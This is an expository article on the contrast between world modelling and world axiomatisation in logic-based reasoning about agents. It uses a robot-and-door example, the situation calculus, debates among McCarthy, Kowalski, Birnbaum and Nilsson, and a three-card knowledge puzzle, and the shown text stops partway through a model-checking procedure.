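# World modelling versus world axiomatisation in logic-based reasoning about agents

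## Two ways to describe a world: sentences and stand-ins

World axiomatisation and world modelling are two ways to describe an environment so that a person or computer can work out what an agent in it will do, or should do. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a robot, a trading program or a card player. Axiomatising a world means writing sentences in a formal language that are true of it, or nearly true, and deriving further sentences from them. Modelling a world means building a specific object that resembles it, such as a simulation program, and studying that object instead.

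The computer scientist David McAllester named this contrast in *World-Modeling vs. World-Axiomatizing* (1999). He argued that modelling is more natural than axiomatising, and his main technical result was an algorithm that computes the exact long-run average reward per step of a robot's program in a modelled world.

A robot at a door illustrates the difference. When the door is closed, the robot pushes it, and each push opens it with probability 0.8. When the door is open, the robot passes through and earns a reward of 1, after which the door swings shut with probability 0.5. If the door stays open, the robot turns round and passes through again. This description is a world model. The axiomatic description instead consists of two sentences without probabilities: at least one of any three successive pushes on a closed door opens it, and the robot passes through whenever the door is open. The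 two descriptions disagree slightly, because the model allows any number of failed pushes in a row, while the axioms allow at most two.

### Sentences, structures and proof

A formal language consists of a fixed stock of symbols and of rules that determine which strings of them are sentences. The standard example is first-order logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out in detail. It has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and two quantifiers, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). For the door, let the variable t range over time steps, write t+1 for the step after t, and use three predicates, Open(t), Push(t) and Pass(t). The rival description then becomes:

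A1: ∀t [(¬Open(t) ∧ Push(t) ∧ ¬Open(t+1) ∧ Push(t+1) ∧ ¬Open(t+2) ∧ Push(t+2)) → Open(t+3)]

A2: ∀t [Open(t) → Pass(t)]

A1 is a roundabout way of putting the claim about three pushes. If the door is still closed at the second push and again at the third, the first two pushes have failed, and so the third must work. The robot's own program contributes one more sentence, that it pushes whenever the door is closed:

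A3: ∀t [¬Open(t) → Push(t)]

An axiom is a sentence that somebody puts forward as true, or approximately true, of the world. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them.

What "follows" means depends on the notion of a structure, which gives meaning to the symbols of a formal language. Ordinary sentences can need similar information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until someone adds that "he" is a certain Alfonso Arblaster and "them" the pigeons in his loft. A structure has a domain, which is a non-empty set of things for the variables to range over, and an interpretation, which assigns a member of the domain to each name, a set of members to each one-place predicate, a set of pairs to each two-place predicate, and so on. In the door example, the natural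 domain is the time steps 0, 1, 2 and onwards, and an interpretation picks out the set of steps at which the door is open, the set at which the robot pushes and the set at which it passes. Such a structure completely describes one endless history of the door.

A structure satisfies a sentence if the sentence is true when its symbols are read as the structure interprets them. We evaluate the smallest parts of the sentence first and work up. Open(3) is true if step 3 belongs to the set of open steps; ¬S is true if S is not; S ∧ T is true if both S and T are; ∀t S is true if S holds for every member t of the domain. Exactly one rule applies at each stage, so every sentence gets a single truth value.

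A theory entails a sentence if every structure that satisfies the theory also satisfies the sentence. Suppose the door is closed at steps 0, 1 and 2. Then the robot pushes at all three steps (A3), the door is open at step 3 (A1), and the robot passes at step 3 (A2). The robot therefore passes at step 3 in every log that satisfies the axioms and has the door closed at those three steps. We can establish this without inspecting the logs, of which there are infinitely many. This reasoning outlines a proof, which is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or derived from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. A machine can check such a list line by line.

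Entailment concerns all structures and proof concerns finite strings of symbols, so it is not obvious that the two should match. The fairly easy direction is soundness, which means that the rules of proof never lead from true sentences to a false one. Kurt Gödel proved the other direction, the completeness theorem, in 1930. It states that whenever a first-order theory entails a sentence, the sentence can be proved from the theory. In first-order logic, then, a sentence is provable from the axioms exactly when it is true in every structure that satisfies them. This equivalence fails for some other logics.

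It also gives a way to show that a sentence cannot be proved from the axioms, which is to find a structure in which the axioms are true and the sentence is false. Nineteenth-century geometers showed this for Euclid's parallel postulate by finding structures that satisfy his other assumptions but violate the postulate.

The drawback is that a proof has to hold even in structures the author of the axioms never thought of. In one structure that satisfies A1 to A3, the robot passes through the door while it is closed, because A2 covers only what happens when the door is open. In another, the robot pushes the door when it is already open, because A3 covers only what happens when the door is closed. The logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann gave an everyday example, which the encyclopedia's entry on model theory repeats: "If there is a son, then there is a father" does not follow by logic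 alone if "son" and "father" are two unconnected predicates, so someone has to write down the connection as an axiom.

### Markov chains and decision processes

The probabilistic description of the door is an example of a Markov chain. A Markov chain has a set of states and, for each state, a probability for every possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and not on how the process reached it. With the robot's program fixed, the door has two states:

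| Present state | Next state closed | Next state open | Reward at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A Markov decision process (MDP) gives a reward and the probabilities of the next states for each state and each action the agent could take there. It does not specify which action the agent takes. The program that chooses the actions is called a controller. Fixing a controller that depends only on the current state, such as "push if closed, pass if open", removes the remaining choices and turns the MDP into a Markov chain with rewards, like the one in the table.

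In an MDP the agent always sees what state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it instead receives an observation whose probability depends on the state. For example, a robot with a poor camera may sometimes mistake a closed door for an open one. The agent has to choose its actions based on its observations so far. McAllester counted MDPs and POMDPs among the models of real probabilistic environments. He also listed Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of some variables depend on others, and the formal models of computer chips that engineers check for design faults.

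### Two meanings of "model"

Logicians use the word "model" in a different sense. For them, a model of a theory is a structure that satisfies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on model theory traces the word to the late Latin *modellus*, a measuring device. By way of moulds and modules, it came to mean a physical object that shows the design of something else, such as the "module" of St Paul's Cathedral that Christopher Wren used to guide the builders. Logical models began as abstract versions of such objects, showing the form of a theory.

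Confusingly, the same entry also describes modelling a phenomenon as constructing a formal theory about it, which in McAllester's vocabulary is axiomatising. Some cases fall between modelling and axiomatising. A differential equation that describes a process is a sentence and the functions that solve it are objects, yet the two carry much the same information. It is safer to call the logician's object a structure and the stand-in a world model.

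The same object can be both a structure that satisfies a theory and a stand-in for part of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives an example from Newton, in which two perfect, homogeneous spheres attract each other in otherwise empty space. The spheres are a structure for Newtonian mechanics because they satisfy its axioms, and they are a stand-in because they represent the sun and the earth. Neither role implies the other. In *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Drew Khlentzos (2025) considers a theory of three sentences about sprinters, according to which two have a certain property and the third lacks it. The theory is also true in a structure that contains only the numbers 3, 4 and 5, if the predicate is read as "is an odd number", but those numbers would be of little use for learning about sprinters.

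A single log of the door's history is a structure for the language of A1 to A3. The Markov chain assigns probabilities to all possible logs, so it is not a structure for that language. Treating the chain as a structure requires a different language, with words for states and probabilities.

### A class of structures or a single object

A theory picks out the class of all structures that satisfy it. The encyclopedia's entry on model theory illustrates this with four axioms for addition: grouping doesn't affect a sum, order doesn't affect it, adding 0 changes nothing, and each element x has a counterpart −x with x + (−x) = 0. The integers satisfy all four, and so do the hours on a clock face, with 12 in the role of 0. These two structures differ on whether any element other than zero gives zero when added to itself. On the clock, 6 + 6 = 12, but no integer other than 0 has this property. The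 axioms therefore entail neither answer, and by soundness neither can be proved from them.

The door axioms leave questions open in the same way. If the door is closed at step 0, is it open at step 1? Some logs that satisfy the axioms have the first push succeed and others have it fail, so the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence Open(1). Logicians call a theory deductively complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. (The completeness theorem is a different matter. It guarantees a proof of whatever a theory entails, and a theory may entail rather little.)

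A single structure settles every question that can be expressed in its language. *A Model for Knowledge*, a textbook chapter on reasoning about what agents know, makes this point about Kripke structures, which are sets of possible worlds with links between the worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. At each world, for every formula, either it or its negation holds, but never both. Similarly, a database's current contents can be treated as a structure and a yes-or-no query as a sentence. The answer is yes if the structure satisfies the sentence. In the Markov chain, the answer to the question about step 1 is 0.8.

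The two kinds of description call for different computations. Theorem proving searches for a derivation of a sentence from a theory, while model checking decides whether a sentence is true in a given structure. Failing to find a proof of Open(1) doesn't show whether the door will open, because the theory may leave the question undecided. A completed model check always determines whether Open(1) is true in the structure being checked.

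A model gives definite answers only to questions that can be put in its terms. The chain has no state for a flat battery or a locked door, so it can't be used to answer questions about them. A definite answer may also be poorly founded. Someone who knows only that pushes usually work must still enter a number in the table before the chain will run, and a guess of 0.8 looks as precise as a measured 0.8. The logician Johan van Benthem generally admires small concrete models. In *The Art of Modeling*, he analyses a game with three cards and three players by drawing a graph of the six possible deals and reading off who knows what. But he grants that one particular model may be "overly exhaustive", and that incomplete descriptions in a language often work better when one wants a general solution that carries over to other cases.

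Collecting every sentence that is true in a structure always gives a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on first-order model theory calls this set the "complete theory" of the structure. The set is deductively complete by construction, which suggests that a single structure will not capture every theory.

### Truth and similarity

An axiom is either true or false of the world. If three pushes in a row fail, A1 is false, even if it had worked well until then. McAllester allowed for this when he described axioms as statements that are "perhaps, approximately, true", though approximate truth itself needs explaining. The philosopher Ronald Giere held in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* that the laws of science, read as universal generalisations, are either vacuously true or else false and known to be false.

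A stand-in is more or less similar to its target in some respects, rather than true or false. The philosopher John Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, notes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when we study how the block stacks, but not how it floats. *World model*, a reference page on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), starts from the idea that a model should be an object of the same type as the world. The page doesn't require an exact match of structure, because an agent cannot hold a perfect copy of the world in its head. It instead recommends a definition with an error parameter, which could be a number or at least an ordering of models by how wrong they are.

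Similarity alone does not make a stand-in a model of its target. A two-state chain with the numbers 0.8 and 0.5 might resemble a faulty traffic light as closely as it resembles a door, and it is a model of the door because somebody uses it as one. Adam Toon notes in *Similarity and Scientific Representation* (2012) that the naive account, on which similarity alone explains how a model represents, has been strongly criticised. Reasoning with a stand-in also poses a practical difficulty, because the reasoner has to translate findings about the stand-in into claims about the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on scientific models gives the example of a ship at a scale of 1:100. Engineers can measure the model hull's water resistance, but they cannot multiply the result by one hundred to get the real hull's resistance, because the relation between the two is not linear.

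Norton's distinction between approximation and idealisation closely fits the contrast between axioms and models. An approximation is an inexact description of the target, while an idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. He illustrates this with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. Its speed v obeys dv/dt = g − kv, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small friction coefficient. The exact solution is v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), which is very nearly gt early in the fall. We can use v = gt to describe the real body, which is an approximation and strictly false. Or we can imagine another body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true, and use this idealisation as a stand-in for the real body.

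It is always possible to get from the idealisation to the approximation by dropping the vacuum and keeping the equation, but the reverse is not always possible. The ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows, so "the ratio is zero" is a good inexact description of very large spheres. But there is no infinite sphere for which it is exactly true, because every point in space is a finite distance from the centre. The completeness theorem, in one of its forms, guarantees that every consistent first-order theory has a structure that satisfies it, but the usual proof builds that structure out of the language itself, with some of its constants as the members of the domain. For A1 to A3, the resulting structure would satisfy every axiom, but a modeller would still have to find something that behaves like the door.

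## The case for axioms

People usually know far too little about their surroundings to build a complete model of them. A customer can count on a shop clerk to accept money, wrap the goods and object to theft, while knowing almost nothing about the clerk's psychology. *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1990) uses this example to show why an intelligent program needs a language that can express partial information. John McCarthy had proposed in the late 1950s that computers should store knowledge as logical sentences.

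A decade later, McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two kinds of adequacy in a description. A description is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. It is epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they have. Describing a gas as a swarm of particles is metaphysically adequate but not epistemologically adequate, because nobody measures the positions of the molecules. We know a particular gas's pressure and temperature instead.

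McCarthy and Hayes then examined what McAllester would call a world model. In this model each person or thing is an automaton, a device whose next state depends on its present state and the signals that reach it. The starting states and outside inputs determine the future. They had four objections to using such a model for particular situations. An automaton that represented one person's knowledge might need 2^(10^10) states. The shape of a lump of clay is hard to encode. Because a person may handle any object in the room, each person would need signal lines to every object. Most seriously, we never know a person well enough to list their internal states.

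The first objection is weaker now than it was, and McCarthy and Hayes themselves noted that a computer program can represent a huge automaton without listing its states. The last objection doesn't depend on hardware. It also applies to probabilities such as the door's 0.8, since McCarthy and Hayes thought the information needed to assign them is not ordinarily available.

McCarthy and Hayes wanted to express knowledge in sentences, but they still used automata to analyse concepts. For example, they used a definite automaton model to say what a counterfactual means. To decide whether a match would have lit if I had struck it yesterday, we take the model as it stood yesterday, cut the line that leads from my head, feed in the signals for striking, and see whether the match lights.

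McCarthy's other argument was practical. Someone who supplies a fact as a sentence need not understand how the receiving program works, and the program can use the fact for purposes that nobody foresaw. "Sentences can be true in much wider contexts than specific programs can be useful," he wrote. The alternative is to change what a program knows by modifying its code or database, which he called "education by brain surgery". But he admitted in 1990 that a general database of common sense that any program could use was still only a goal. He also granted, in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, that acting on stored sentences is slow, and he expected a large system to compile some of its knowledge into faster forms. For example, a ball player keeps his eye on the ball by habit, but he also knows the rule as a sentence and can pass it on.

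### What a sentence can leave open

Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, made the stronger claim that only systems based on formal logic and deduction had so far dealt with certain problems of incomplete knowledge, and that probably no others could. A standard example, which goes back to Moore, has three blocks in a row. Block A is green, block C is blue, and the colour of block B, which lies between them, is unknown. We can still deduce that a green block is next to one that isn't green, although we can't say which pair makes this true. If B is green, then B and C are such a pair. If B is not green, then A and B are.

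The reasoning depends on a sentence of the form "B is green or B is not green", which is true whichever colour B has. Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, listed four things that some rival notations could not express and first-order logic can:

- one of two facts holds, without specifying which;
- a fact does not hold, without specifying what holds instead;
- every member of a class has a property, without a list of the members;
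- some member of a class has a property, without naming it.

The last of these matters especially in reasoning about other agents. Reichgelt (1989) points out in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief* that I may believe that you believe that somebody proved Fermat's last theorem, even if I cannot name the person.

McCarthy illustrates general laws with a can of food. A container is sterile if every bacterium in it is dead, anything inside a hot container is hot, and a hot bacterium is dead. From these laws and the fact that the can is hot, a short first-order proof shows that the can is sterile, without mentioning any particular bacterium. McCarthy also wrote the facts in Prolog, a programming language that uses a restricted form of logic, and the program reached the same answer by going through a list of bacteria one at a time. A simulation that tracked each bacterium would have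 to include a specific number of them, and nobody knows how many there are.

A modeller can handle the three blocks by building two models, one for each possibility about B. How far this method extends is partly a mathematical question, but it is already difficult to use in the example of the can, where it would need a separate model for every possible number of bacteria inside.

Reichgelt reports a further reason for using logic, given by Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969. The structures of first-order logic determine what a sentence means independently of the program that reasons with it. A1 is true in certain logs of the door and false in others, whichever program stores it. We can therefore decide whether an inference from A1 is legitimate before writing a program to draw it. If the meaning of a data structure depended on what a program did with it, every change to the program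 could change the program's beliefs.

### The door in the situation calculus

The situation calculus, which McCarthy and Hayes set out in their 1969 paper, is a first-order language for actions and change. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, though we only ever state some of the facts about it. A fluent is a function of situations, such as whether it is raining at a given place. The expression result(p, σ, s) denotes the situation after person p carries out action σ in situation s. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, later developed a version in which a situation is a history of actions. S0 is the empty history, and do(a, s) is the history s followed by the action a.

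In this language an action has only one outcome, but a push on the door may work or fail. The usual remedy is to split the push into two actions, pushOK and pushFail, and let nature choose between them. Passing through the door splits in the same way into passShut, after which the door swings shut, and passStay, after which it stays open. Two fluents are enough to describe the state of the door. Open(s) is true if the door is open, and fails(s) is the number of failed pushes since the last successful one.

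The first group of axioms gives the preconditions. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s, ↔ means "if and only if", and each formula holds for every s:

Poss(pushOK, s) ↔ ¬Open(s)

Poss(pushFail, s) ↔ ¬Open(s) ∧ fails(s) < 2

Poss(passShut, s) ↔ Open(s)

Poss(passStay, s) ↔ Open(s)

The second formula does the work of A1, because nature cannot choose a failure after two failures in a row. The last two exclude the unintended structures in which the robot walks through a closed door. Next come the effect axioms, which state what each action changes:

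Open(do(pushOK, s))

¬Open(do(passShut, s))

fails(do(pushOK, s)) = 0

fails(do(pushFail, s)) = fails(s) + 1

Finally, two axioms describe the start: ¬Open(S0) and fails(S0) = 0.

### The frame problem

These axioms don't entail that the door is still closed after a failed push. The effect axioms for pushFail mention only the count of failures, so in some structures a "failed" push opens the door. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this difficulty with a man who looks up a telephone number and then dials it. They could not prove that he reaches the other person, because nothing in their premises implied that he still had the telephone after consulting the directory. They named this the frame problem. They calculated that with n actions and m fluents, we might have to write mn extra conditions about what stays the same.

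The door has four actions and two fluents, which makes eight action-fluent pairs. The effect axioms cover four of them, and the other four need frame axioms such as Open(do(pushFail, s)) ↔ Open(s). If we add the door's colour as a fluent, we need four more frame axioms, one for each action, because none of the actions repaints the door.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested declaring which fluents an action changes and presuming that the rest stay as they were. They also sketched an operator meaning "normally", an early step towards default reasoning, and warned that their ideas about it were "very tentative". Reiter published a solution for deterministic actions in 1991 that stays within ordinary logic. For each fluent F, we collect the conditions under which an action makes it true, γ⁺, and the conditions under which an action makes it false, γ⁻. We then assume that these conditions are complete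 and write a single successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F is true after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or when it was true already and the action doesn't make it false. For the door, this gives:

Open(do(a, s)) ↔ a = pushOK ∨ (Open(s) ∧ a ≠ passShut)

Describing the door's colour now takes one axiom instead of four. A similar axiom describes the count of failures, which rises by one if a is pushFail, becomes zero if a is pushOK, and otherwise stays the same. We also need to state that the four action names stand for different actions.

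This economy depends on the assumption that the list of causes is complete. If a gust of wind can open the door, the axiom for Open is false. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, objected to a more basic feature of the situation calculus, the idea that each action transforms the state of the whole world. In his draft chapter *The Changing World*, he blamed this idea for making reasoning with the older kind of frame axiom "computationally explosive". To work out the state after a sequence of actions, an agent would have to know about everything else that happened in the meantime. His alternative, the event calculus, deals with local facts. A fact holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it.

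Research on this problem has gone well by the standards of the field. According to the survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, time is the only domain of common sense in which representation is nearly solved.

### Answering a question by regression

Suppose the robot has pushed the closed door twice without success. Let s1 be do(pushFail, S0) and s2 be do(pushFail, s1). The third push can also fail exactly when Poss(pushFail, s2) is true. Regression is a way to check this. It repeatedly replaces a statement about one situation with an equivalent statement about the situation one action earlier, until the statement refers only to S0.

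1. By the precondition axiom, Poss(pushFail, s2) is equivalent to ¬Open(s2) ∧ fails(s2) < 2.
2. The last action in s2 was pushFail, which leaves Open as it was and adds one to the count. The statement therefore becomes ¬Open(s1) ∧ fails(s1) + 1 < 2.
3. The same step takes us back to the start: ¬Open(S0) ∧ fails(S0) + 2 < 2.
4. Since fails(S0) = 0, the second part reduces to 2 < 2, which is false.

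The third push therefore cannot fail. Nature's only remaining choice is pushOK, after which the door is open. Line 4 does not use the fact that the door was closed at the start, so we would get the same answer about the third failure without it.

Reiter proved that the method is general. A statement about the outcome of a specific sequence of actions follows from the whole theory exactly when its regressed form follows from the axioms about S0 and the axioms that distinguish the actions. A reasoner can turn a question about the future into one about the present and use an ordinary theorem prover to try to answer it.

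### Controllers and guaranteed reward

A controller usually contains loops, so no single sequence of actions describes it. McCarthy and Hayes already wrote strategies as small programs. In one, John walks 17 blocks south, turns right and keeps walking until he reaches Chestnut Street. They used Zohar Manna's method to construct a sentence of first-order logic whose proof would show that the program ends with John at home. The proof needs facts about geography, including that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks away.

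In 1997 Hector Levesque, Reiter and colleagues turned this approach into a programming language, Golog. A Golog program combines actions with constructs such as "if" and "while", and it can leave a choice open. The axioms already determine what the actions do, so the programmer doesn't write code for their effects. Each program δ corresponds to a formula Do(δ, s, s′), which means that δ can start in situation s and finish in situation s′. For a single action a, the formula is Poss(a, s) ∧ s′ = do(a, s). For two programs in sequence, it requires a situation in between, where the first can finish and the second can start. For a choice between two programs, written δ1 | δ2, it requires that at least one of them can lead from s to s′.

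One round of the door controller looks like this:

[while ¬Open do (pushOK | pushFail)]; (passShut | passStay)

A Golog interpreter searches for a proof that the program can finish, then extracts the actions from that proof. For this program, it could assume success by selecting pushOK, even though nature determines the outcome. To guarantee a property of the robot, we have to show that it holds for every s′ that satisfies Do(δ, S0, s′).

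The regression above supplies what we need. If a round starts with the door closed, the robot pushes at most three times and then passes through. If the door is open, the robot passes at once. The longest possible round consists of two failed pushes, one successful push and one passage, which makes four steps with a total reward of 1. The count of failures is back at zero when the next round begins, so the same limit applies again. In the language of A1 to A3, this means:

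∀t [Pass(t) ∨ Pass(t+1) ∨ Pass(t+2) ∨ Pass(t+3)]

After n steps the robot has earned at least n/4, rounded down to a whole number, so its long-run average reward is at least 1/4 per step. This bound cannot be improved, because a log in which the longest round repeats for ever satisfies all the axioms, and the average reward in that log is exactly 1/4 per step.

In the most favourable log, the first push works and the door never swings shut again. The robot then earns a reward at every step after the first, so its average reward per step approaches 1. Since the reward per step can never exceed 1, the axioms give no useful upper bound. The range from 1/4 to 1 may be too wide to help someone choose between two robots. Probabilistic extensions of Golog can narrow it, but they require numerical probabilities.

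The lower bound, however, holds for many doors that the Markov chain describes badly. The door may stick more often in wet weather, or its failures may come in pairs, and the robot will still average at least 1/4, as long as pushes never fail three times in a row.

### Kowalski's axioms without structures

Hayes and Nilsson relied on structures to explain what an agent's axioms mean. Kowalski, in *Logic without Model Theory*, thought these structures were unnecessary. On his account, an agent receives an endless stream of input sentences and has to fit each one into its knowledge base, usually before the next arrives. Suppose the input is that smoke is coming from the kitchen. The agent already believes that smoke is caused by an earlier ignition and that fire soon follows ignition, so it derives that there is or soon will be a fire in the kitchen. A later input that reports fire confirms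 this conclusion, and one that reports a smoke machine probably refutes it. The agent compares sentences only with other sentences, and Kowalski wrote that, for all it can tell, their source might be some form of virtual reality.

He distinguished four cases. If the new sentence already follows from the knowledge base, the agent adds nothing, but the beliefs it used in the derivation gain support. If the new sentence makes some older beliefs redundant, it can replace them. If it contradicts the knowledge base, the agent has to reject one of the conflicting sentences. For example, a third failed push in a row would be a contradiction, and the robot would have to give up A1 or distrust its sensor. If the agent finds none of these relations in the time available, it adds the sentence, or preferably a hypothesis that would explain it.

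Kowalski also argued that structures make poor knowledge bases. If we store what is true at different times as a set of possible worlds, we have to repeat a fact, such as that Mary is at work, in every world where it holds. Such a structure also can't contain the rule that whenever Mary stays late at work, she drives there in the morning.

Kowalski's proposal has to replace two things that structures provide: an account of what follows from what, and an account of how sentences relate to the world. For the first, he defined a consequence of a theory as a sentence that must hold whatever complete stream of inputs arrives. A complete stream is a full list of the simple facts that can be stated using the names in the language, which logicians call a Herbrand interpretation. For sentences in the standard form that Kowalski used, his definition agrees with the usual one. But such a list settles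 every sentence of the language, just as a structure does. Kowalski acknowledged this resemblance, and his definition replaces structures with simpler ones made of symbols.

The second replacement is less convincing. If the robot's sensors jam and report an endless series of successful passages while it stands in front of a closed door, the inputs agree with one another and with everything the robot derives, so its beliefs count as true by Kowalski's standard. That may be the best standard the robot itself can apply, but an engineer who wants to know whether the robot gets through the door needs one that refers to the door itself. Kowalski granted that he had said very little about how an agent's outputs affect its environment. His chapter *The Changing World* also brings the structures back, defining truth relative to "world structures" whose individuals have "a kind of external existence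 that is independent of language". His account of assimilation describes well how an agent might maintain its axioms, but an outside observer can't use it to determine whether those axioms are correct.

### Birnbaum's attack and the replies

The most direct attack on the logical approach came from within AI, in Birnbaum's *Rigor mortis* (1991), a reply to Nilsson. Birnbaum began by conceding that AI needs explicit sentences that a program can apply to new purposes, and that disjunction, negation and quantifiers seemed indispensable. But he rejected the hope that knowledge could be described completely independently of its use.

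Birnbaum's evidence came from QA3, Cordell Green's theorem-proving program of the late 1960s. On harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, QA3's success depended critically on how Green formulated the axioms. A program may find a proof from one set of axioms but never find it from a logically equivalent set. Moore had drawn a milder lesson from the experiments of that period, which was that deduction needed better control and the computational properties of axioms needed more attention. This defends logic against the charge that it is bound to be inefficient, but it also supports much of Birnbaum's position, since anyone who attends to the computational properties of axioms is already thinking about how a program will use them.

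Birnbaum's other main objection concerned inconsistency. No structure satisfies a contradictory set of sentences. If structures determine what an agent's beliefs mean, then a single contradiction leaves the whole set of beliefs without meaning, and every sentence follows from that set. Real agents make mistakes in perception and learning, so they will surely hold some conflicting beliefs.

Birnbaum reports that McCarthy answered this at a workshop in 1987. McCarthy proposed qualifying each belief with the condition that the objects it concerns are not abnormal, combining the qualified beliefs, and considering only the structures with as few abnormal objects as possible. He called this kind of reasoning circumscription. Birnbaum replied that the combined theory would have structures, but that nobody could tell whether they were the intended ones. He pointed to an example by Steve Hanks and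 Drew McDermott, in which someone loads a gun and later fires it at a man named Fred. We expect Fred to die, but circumscription also allows structures in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded before it is fired and Fred survives.

Birnbaum thought we expect Fred's death because we prefer stories in which events have known causes. Successor state axioms, which Reiter published in the same year as Birnbaum's article, use much the same idea. The gun stays loaded unless one of the listed actions unloads it, and regression then shows that Fred dies. But Birnbaum also noted that we would be less sure of Fred's death if we had left the room for twenty minutes, because something might have happened to the gun. An axiom that lists every possible cause cannot account for that doubt unless its author thought of it beforehand.

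Nilsson had already answered several of these complaints in his paper. He accepted that his axioms would turn out to be inaccurate, but replied that scientific theories do too and are useful in the meantime. He also allowed an agent to hold several theories that contradict one another and to use a further theory to choose among them for a given problem. Birnbaum objected that this abandons the idea that knowledge can be represented independently of its use, which was supposed to distinguish the logical approach.

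Nilsson conceded that when a designer can build part of the intended structure as a working program, evaluating a sentence in that program usually takes less computation than proving it. He also granted that a proof may be more than we need, because it covers every structure and all that matters is whether the sentence is true in the intended one. These concessions bring him much closer to world modelling. He expected efficient systems to rely heavily on evaluation and to keep deduction as a fall-back. Birnbaum asked why, in that case, we would ever care about anything else.

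## The case for models

*Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto* (Halpern and Vardi, 1991) opposed the standard way of representing what an agent knows, in which a designer writes a list of formulas and the agent knows a fact if it is provable from the list. Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi proposed instead to represent the agent's knowledge by a structure and evaluate sentences in it. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1994), in *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases*, later described choosing a suitable structure as the key step in this approach. Philosophie.ch lists a second version of the manifesto in a volume of papers in honour of John McCarthy.

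McAllester cited the manifesto eight years later. Halpern and Vardi were concerned with what agents know, but he made the broader claim that modelling is the more natural way to describe the world in general. His evidence was existing practice, from chip verification to POMDPs, and he cited works including a 1990 paper by J. R. Burch and colleagues on checking models with 10^20 states and more. One could accept the manifesto and reject McAllester's claim, for instance by using a model to work out who knows what and axioms to describe how doors behave.

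### Three players and three cards

The card game that van Benthem analyses shows the method at its best. Three players receive one card each from a deck of three, which are red, white and blue, and each player sees only their own card. We write rwb for the deal in which player 1 has red, player 2 has white and player 3 has blue, and we suppose that this is the actual deal. There are six possible deals, and each is a world in the Kripke structure. Two worlds have a link for a player if that player holds the same card in both, since the player then cannot tell them apart:

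| World | Link for player 1 | Link for player 2 | Link for player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rwb | rbw | bwr | wrb |
| rbw | rwb | wbr | brw |
| wrb | wbr | brw | rwb |
| wbr | wrb | rbw | bwr |
| brw | bwr | wrb | rbw |
| bwr | brw | rwb | wbr |

Every world also has a link to itself for every player. The truth condition for knowledge is short. Player i knows φ (written Kᵢφ) at a world s exactly if φ is true at every world that s links to for i.

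We can now read off who knows what at rwb. Player 1 knows that he has the red card, because he has it in both worlds he considers possible, rwb and rbw. Player 2 doesn't know this, because her link leads to bwr, where player 1 has blue. Player 1 also knows that player 2 doesn't know, because she doesn't know in either of the worlds he considers possible. We have just seen this for rwb, and at rbw her link leads to wbr, where player 1 has white.

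The last answer depended on wbr, a deal that player 1 can rule out by looking at his own card. The structure has to include worlds that a player knows are not the actual one, because the player may think that someone else considers them possible. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point with a two-player version of the game.

Now player 2 asks player 1, "Do you have the blue card?" If she is sincere, she doesn't have it. We delete the two worlds in which she does, rbw and wbr, and four remain. At rwb, the only other world player 1 considered possible was rbw, so he now knows the deal. Player 3 learns nothing about the cards, since he holds the blue one. But he learns that player 1 now knows the deal, because player 1 knows it in both of the worlds that player 3 considers possible.

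Player 1 truthfully answers "No", which removes bwr and brw and leaves rwb and wrb, with a link between them for player 3. Players 1 and 2 now know the deal, but player 3 doesn't. It is also common knowledge that players 1 and 2 know the deal, which means that everyone knows that they do, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. In a Kripke structure, a sentence is common knowledge at a world if it is true at every world we can reach by following any number of links.

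The result depends on whether we take player 2's question as sincere. Van Benthem mentions in a note that the question may carry no information, and leaves that case to the reader. If she might be bluffing, the question deletes no worlds. The answer then deletes bwr and brw from the original six, leaving rwb, rbw, wrb and wbr. Player 2 knows the deal, as in the sincere case, but player 1 doesn't, because he can't rule out rbw. The structure doesn't settle whether player 2 was sincere, so the modeller has to decide.

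### Labelling the worlds

For longer sentences, it is safer to follow a fixed procedure, such as the one in *Completeness and Complexity*, the third chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*. We list all the parts of the sentence that are themselves sentences, from shortest to longest. Taking each part in turn, we label every world with either that part or its negation. For "not" and "and", we need only the labels already at the same world. For Kᵢφ, we follow agent i's links from the world and label it with Kᵢφ if every world they lead to is labelled φ.

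Suppose player 2 has asked her question and player 1 hasn't yet answered. Let w₂ be the sentence "player 2 has the white card". We want to know whether player 2 is unaware that player 1 has worked out her card, which is the sentence ¬K₂K₁w₂. It has four parts, counting itself:

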